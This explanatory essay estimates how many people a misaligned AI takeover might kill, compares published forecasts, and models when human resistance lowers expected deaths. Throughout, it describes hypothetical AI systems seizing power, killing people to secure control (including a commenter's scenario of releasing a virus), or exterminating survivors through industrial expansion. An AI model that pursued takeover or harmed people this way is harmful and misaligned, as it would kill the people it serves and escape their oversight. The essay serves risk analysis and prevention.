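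Perhaps the most common argument against extinction by AI in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was that killing all but 5,000 people would be incredibly difficult, according to a participant quoted in AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* The tournament, a forecasting exercise, defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. Many people already live in remote and harsh places, and an AI might not bother to hunt them if they posed no threat.

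AISafety.info replies that survivors could still die from the side effects of the AI's industry. A nuclear explosion has a limited blast radius, but an industry that keeps growing could cover the planet or take it apart. These side effects are also the main gap in RAND's claim that extinction couldn't happen by accident. RAND's team studied deliberate attacks, but enough waste heat could kill the last survivors even if the AI was no longer tracking them.

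### How powerful would the AI have to be?

For resistance to cause extinction, an AI has to be weak enough for people to threaten it but strong enough to kill all of them. An AI that meets one of these requirements is less likely to meet the other. If it can run every power station without people and hunt survivors in the Arctic, it can probably also protect itself by policing people instead of killing them. An AI that still depends on human engineers has good reason to fear resistance, but it would risk its own survival by trying to kill everyone.

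There could still be a dangerous period in between. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes argues that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity as a whole would have to guard against missiles, sabotage and rival AIs. The commenter argues that once the AI had enough robots to maintain itself, releasing a deadly virus would make the rest of its plan much simpler.

The length of that period depends on how fast the AI's industry grows. Suppose its industry has to grow 100-fold between when the AI stops needing people and when it can safely ignore them. That takes about 6.6 doublings, or eight years at Damon Binder's rate of one doubling every 1.2 years. If the industry doubled every week, the same growth would take less than seven weeks. Slow growth would give people more time to defeat the AI, but the AI would also have a reason to kill them for much longer.

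Even if human resistance threatened a misaligned AI, the AI might not need to kill everyone. If a virus killed 99.9% of people, eight million would survive, probably without working missile bases or chip factories. An AI that only wanted to be safe could stop there. If it also wanted Earth's resources and placed no value on people, the survivors would still face its industrial expansion, with almost no means of resisting it.

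## How much does resistance change the expected number of deaths?

Resistance would probably make successful takeovers deadlier, but it would still save lives overall if it stopped enough attempts. Most published estimates don't show whether it would stop enough, because they give the share of people who would die if an AI took over and leave out those who would live because a takeover failed.

### Greenblatt's estimate, route by route

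In his notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt estimates the deaths from each of his three routes to mass death, assuming a takeover succeeds.

| Why people die | Chance that a large share die | Chance of extinction | Expected share who die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| The AI wants to kill them | 8% | 4% | about 7% |
| Killing helps the AI win or keep power | no figure | 5% | 25% |

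Greenblatt gives no expected death toll for an AI that wants to kill people. The 7% here is based on the assumption that such an AI kills three-quarters of humanity when it kills many people but not everyone. The last row applies only if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction.

He puts the overall chance of extinction at about 25%, and thinks about 35% of people would die on average in the other 75% of cases:

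$$0.25+0.75\times0.35\approx0.51.$$

He doesn't show how he gets the 35%, but there is a simple way to check the total. If the three routes are independent, the share of people who survive all of them is

$$0.70\times0.93\times0.75\approx0.49,$$

so about 51% die. The same method gives a 22% chance of extinction, slightly below his rounded figure.

It also gives a rough idea of how many deaths resistance could add. Without the killing that helps an AI win or keep power, about 65% of people would survive ($0.70\times0.93$) and 35% would die. That killing therefore adds about 16 percentage points to the share who die, or 1.3 billion people in a world of eight billion. The increase is smaller than the 25% of humanity killed for this reason because about a third of those people would have died anyway from the other two causes.

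People probably couldn't avoid all of those 1.3 billion deaths by staying peaceful. An AI might kill them because they could resist later, and Greenblatt also includes deaths from failed takeover attempts by other AIs.

Under his later, more pessimistic figures for expansion (35% for mass death and 25% for extinction), resistance adds slightly fewer expected deaths, because more people would die without it. If his allowance for less deadly outcomes stays the same, expansion kills about 39% of people on average. The total rises to about 57%, but killing to win or keep power now adds only 14 percentage points.

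One reader of the notes on Redwood Research's site is much more pessimistic, giving at most a 10–15% chance that an AI would care even a little about keeping people alive, including for trade. Most of that chance comes from possible trade with aliens, and only about 1% from concern for people that the AI picked up in training. If everyone dies whenever the AI doesn't care, expansion kills at least 85% of people in expectation. Killing another quarter of humanity during the takeover would then raise expected deaths by less than four percentage points, because those people had at most a 15% chance of surviving anyway.

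Greenblatt has also revised his estimates downward. His first figures under *But why would the AI kill us?* implied a one in three chance of extinction, and he later lowered this there to at most one in five, with a 40% chance that more than half of people die. A difference of a few points between two of his estimates therefore doesn't mean much.

### Christiano, Soares and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano gives a similar figure in a comment under the same post, where he writes that a takeover has "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" of killing billions of people. In 2023 he separately put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most humans would die because of one at 11%, again half. He warned that these were rough guesses and that he might answer the same question with 33%, 50% or 66% on different days.

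Christiano also guessed that AIs built by humans would have about a 50% chance of taking over if nobody tried to prevent it, compared with 15% given the efforts he expects. (His 22% also includes takeovers by later AIs that other AIs build.) If half of these takeovers killed most of humanity in either case, the efforts he expects would cut the chance of mass death from 25% to about 7.5%.

Most of that effort would be safety research, caution by companies, and laws, so this isn't an estimate of what fighting an AI would achieve. Christiano also doubts that "no effort" describes a coherent scenario. Still, prevention lowers the chance of mass death by about 17 percentage points, while killing for power adds less than four. Greenblatt estimates that such killing adds 16 points, but only if there is a takeover, which Christiano puts at 22%. If early resistance provides even a modest part of the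 benefit of prevention, it could save more people than later fighting would kill.

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky expect nearly everyone to die. Carl Shulman, commenting under Soares's post, says Yudkowsky has called this nearly certain on podcasts. Soares is more cautious in his replies, where he isn't highly confident in ruling out a small future for humanity in an alien zoo, on an asteroid turned into a computer, or even around a star of its own. But every plausible way he sees for humanity to continue first involves something he would call death. On this view, fighting an AI that is about to win can hardly make things worse.

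### Levin's 89%

John-Clark Levin's figures cover futures with and without a takeover. He gives a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. If the middle outcomes kill half of humanity on average, the expected share who die is

$$0.29+0.08\times0.5=0.33.$$

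Levin says this comes to around 89% if there is a takeover. He doesn't show the calculation, but dividing by the combined chance of the two deadlier outcomes gives the same result:

$$\frac{0.29+0.04}{0.29+0.08}=\frac{0.33}{0.37}\approx0.89.$$

If that is how Levin got it, he counts none of the 63% as takeovers. But an AI could seize all power and kill hardly anyone, and Greenblatt would call that a takeover. Suppose, for illustration, that 21 of Levin's 63 percentage points are takeovers of this kind. The expected share of people who die in a takeover is then $0.33/0.58$, or about 57%, even though Levin's forecast hasn't changed.

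Some of the 8% might also be wars that people won, which wouldn't be takeovers. If all of the 8% were such wars, the result would be 100% without the bloodless takeovers and 58% with them. So the bloodless takeovers affect the comparison with Greenblatt far more than these wars do.

Part of the gap between 89% and Greenblatt's 50% may therefore come from what Levin and Greenblatt count as a takeover. They still disagree about how people would die. Extinction accounts for about half of the deaths that Greenblatt expects (25 points out of 51), but nearly nine-tenths of those that Levin expects (29 out of 33). Counting more takeovers that kill no one wouldn't change either fraction. Levin's extinction group includes a few survivors in zoos, but far too few to explain the difference.

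### How resistance can make takeovers deadlier and still save lives

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an AI tries to take over in each of 100 possible histories. If nobody resists, every attempt succeeds and kills 30% of people. If people resist, 80 attempts fail and kill 5% of people each, while the other 20 succeed and kill 90% each.

| | Nobody resists | People resist |
|---|---|---|
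| Successful takeovers | 100 | 20 |
| Share who die in a successful takeover | 30% | 90% |
| Share who die in a failed attempt | none fail | 5% |
| Average share who die per attempt | 30% | 22% |

The average death toll with resistance is $0.8\times5\%+0.2\times90\%=22\%$, about a quarter lower than without it. If we looked only at successful takeovers, resistance would appear to triple the death toll.

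In this example, resistance makes the winning AIs more violent. But takeovers could become deadlier on average even if resistance had no effect on how any AI behaved. Suppose 50 AIs would each kill 5% of people if they took over, and another 50 would each kill 55%, for an average of 30%. People stop 45 of the gentler AIs and 35 of the ruthless ones, without provoking any of them. Ruthless AIs now carry out 15 of the 20 remaining takeovers, so the average death toll in a takeover rises to 42.5%. It rises only because resistance stopped more of the gentler AIs, which statisticians call a selection effect.

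Successful takeovers could also look less deadly if people mostly stopped the weak or hurried AIs, which may kill more people. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill more people, and they should be easier to stop. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a small poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, the organiser says that a model rushing to act before its developer replaced it would probably need violence or the threat of it, whereas one that had escaped could take its time, become more capable and win with less bloodshed.

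The death toll in successful takeovers is therefore poor evidence about whether people should give in or whether resisting is safe. To judge resistance, one has to estimate how many people would die if it succeeded, if it failed, and if nobody tried it.

### How likely does success have to be?

Let $e$ be the share of people who would die if everyone submitted, $k$ the share who would die if resistance failed, and $f$ the share who would die if it succeeded. If resistance has a chance $p$ of success, the expected share who die is $pf+(1-p)k$. This is lower than $e$ when

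$$p>\frac{k-e}{k-f},$$

provided that failed resistance kills more people than submission, and successful resistance kills fewer.

Suppose failed resistance kills 90% of people and successful resistance kills 5%. If submission would kill 30%, resistance saves lives on average only if its chance of success is above 71%. If submission would kill 80%, a 12% chance is enough.

We can use the published estimates for $e$ if we exclude the killing that helps an AI win or keep power. They were not made for this purpose, so the results are rough.

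| Whose estimate | Share who die if people submit | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's notes | 35% | 65% |
| Greenblatt's later comments | 43% | 55% |
| The reader on Redwood Research's site | at least 85% | at most 6% |
| Soares and Yudkowsky | nearly everyone | almost any chance is enough |

Someone who can't decide between these views can average them. With equal weight on 35% and 85%, the expected death toll from submission is 60%, and resistance needs about a 35% chance of success. This assumes that the chance of success is the same on both views. If an AI that cared nothing for people were also harder to beat, the threshold would be higher.

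The assumption that failed resistance kills 90% of people also matters a great deal. On average, about 51% of people die in the takeovers Greenblatt describes. If failed resistance killed that share instead, a 35% chance of success would be enough. But his average includes takeovers in which hardly anyone fights back, so it probably understates the deaths from failed resistance.

The kind of resistance matters at least as much. Switching off a suspicious system early on might kill nobody, and a failed attempt might raise the eventual death toll only slightly, from 30% to 35%. Such an attempt would reduce the expected number of deaths if its chance of success were above about 14%.

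Last resorts are much harder to justify. Suppose people could stop the AI only by doing as much harm as a large nuclear war, so that a quarter of humanity would die even if they succeeded. If failure would kill 90% and submission 30%, they would need a 92% chance of success for resistance not to raise the expected number of deaths. Given Vermeer's doubts about the available tools, a chance that high seems unattainable once an AI has spread around the world. If submission would kill 80%, the threshold would be only 15%, and the last resort could be justified.

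#### Having to win more than once

The formula covers a single takeover attempt, but after stopping one AI, people could still build another. In the earlier example, resistance succeeds 80% of the time, and 22% of people die on average. If a second AI attempts a takeover whenever people defeat the first, with the same odds and the same shares of the remaining people dying, the average toll rises to 39%. That is already higher than the 30% who would die if people submitted to the first AI, assuming it then prevented any others from taking over.

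A victory is therefore worth much more if people use it to prevent the next attempt. They might also become better at resisting, or frightened enough to stop building such systems. But if they carried on as before, even a strong defence would eventually fail.

#### What else people would lose

The formula also leaves out deterrence. An AI that expects people to resist may never attack, so a policy of resisting can save lives that any calculation assuming a war is already under way would miss.

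It also treats a takeover that kills nobody as harmless, although people would lose control over their future. Suppose someone considers this loss as bad as the death of a share $h$ of everyone alive. They would suffer it if they submitted or if resistance failed, but not if resistance succeeded, so the condition becomes

$$p>\frac{k-e}{k-f+h}.$$

If losing control is as bad as everyone dying, then $h=1$, the 71% threshold falls to 32%, and the 12% threshold falls to about 5%. On this view, people should be much more willing to fight, even when fighting increases the expected number of deaths.

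People who care most about avoiding extinction might be less willing to resist. They can use the original formula with the chance of extinction in place of the share who die. If submission almost never led to extinction but failed resistance often did, they would want to be nearly certain of winning before resisting. Survivors under an AI's rule could at least have descendants, while extinction would end any chance of recovery.

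### What forecasters expect

Forecasters in large surveys consider a catastrophe that leaves many survivors much more likely than extinction, but the surveys don't cover how many people would die with and without resistance.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.1% and 0.38%. The two groups still disagreed after months of debate.

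Extinction was thus about a quarter as likely as catastrophe in the experts' forecasts, and less than a fifth as likely in the superforecasters'. In Levin's estimate, extinction or something close to it makes up 78% of the cases in which more than 1% of people die (29 points out of 37). The gap is large, but the forecasters weren't considering only takeovers. Terrorists who used AI to make a virus, for example, could kill a tenth of humanity without coming close to killing everyone. Dividing the median forecast for extinction by the median for catastrophe is also only a rough way to compare them.

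The tournament is now old, and its participants underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their predictions with the scores that language models later achieved. Experts had given the actual result on a mathematics test a 21% chance, and superforecasters had given it 9%. The figures were 25% and 7% for a test covering many academic subjects, and 44% and 20% for a reading test. These errors are a reason to trust the superforecasters' low estimates of risk less, though they don't show that the superforecasters are wrong about how many people an AI would kill.

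In a newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. In the rapid case, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. A 10% chance of such a catastrophe would add between 1% and 10% of humanity, or 80 million to 800 million people, to the expected death toll, depending on how many people it killed.

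Some of the forecasters expected smaller disasters to make governments act before AI killed a tenth of humanity, so the lower forecasts of catastrophe are partly due to a belief that people will respond in time. Such disasters seem likely to come first. The median expert gives a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Experts also give even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The survey closed on 10 June 2026, about a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so the answers don't reflect how people responded to it.

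Other surveys are harder to use because they combine death with loss of control. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the wording of an AI Impacts survey that asked researchers about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Half of them gave a probability of 5% or more. Someone who expected a bloodless takeover and someone who expected everyone to die could have given the same answer.

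A February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers in existential risk also combined extinction with permanent disempowerment. The median estimate was a 25% chance of one or the other before 2100, but one respondent put extinction alone below 10%. The organisers invited people who already worked on these dangers, so the group was probably more worried than most experts.

*Quick polls on AGI doom* reported separate forecasts for mass loss of life and for disempowerment without it. The median answer was 15% for each, which would fit Christiano's view that about half of takeovers kill most people. But only 12 people answered the question about deaths, and no more than seven answered the one about disempowerment. About 80% of the 21 people who defined "doom" did not include disempowerment, so forecasters and their readers can mean quite different things by the word.

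The format of a question can greatly change the answer. Researchers on the 2022 tournament also asked members of the public how likely human extinction was by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but about one in 15 million when they answered with odds. Experts who have thought about the subject for years may be less affected by the format, but nobody has tested how much less.

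### Does the number matter?

Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreements about the death toll shouldn't change what most people do. In his view, it would make little difference to learn that a takeover would kill 90% of people on average instead of 25%, or that it had a 90% chance of causing extinction instead of 10%. Levin agrees, though his own estimate is much higher. Christiano considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%.

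The case for preventing takeovers seems to hold whether they would kill few people or many. A safety measure that reduced the chance of a takeover by ten percentage points would save 200 million people on average if takeovers killed 25% of humanity, and 720 million if they killed 90%. Almost anyone would want such a measure in either case.

Shulman objects that the expected number of deaths still matters for what people tell the public. Most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so telling them that death is nearly certain could mislead them if it isn't. He compares this to climate activists claiming that missing an emissions target would soon kill everyone. Soares rejects the charge and replies that his post is only about why an AI that was completely indifferent to people would kill them.

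The share of people expected to die under the AI's rule also matters much more once a takeover has begun. A government that expected 30% to die would need a 71% chance of winning to justify a war in which defeat would kill 90%, while one that expected 80% to die would need only a 12% chance. If each had a 40% chance of winning, the first should try to negotiate and the second should fight.
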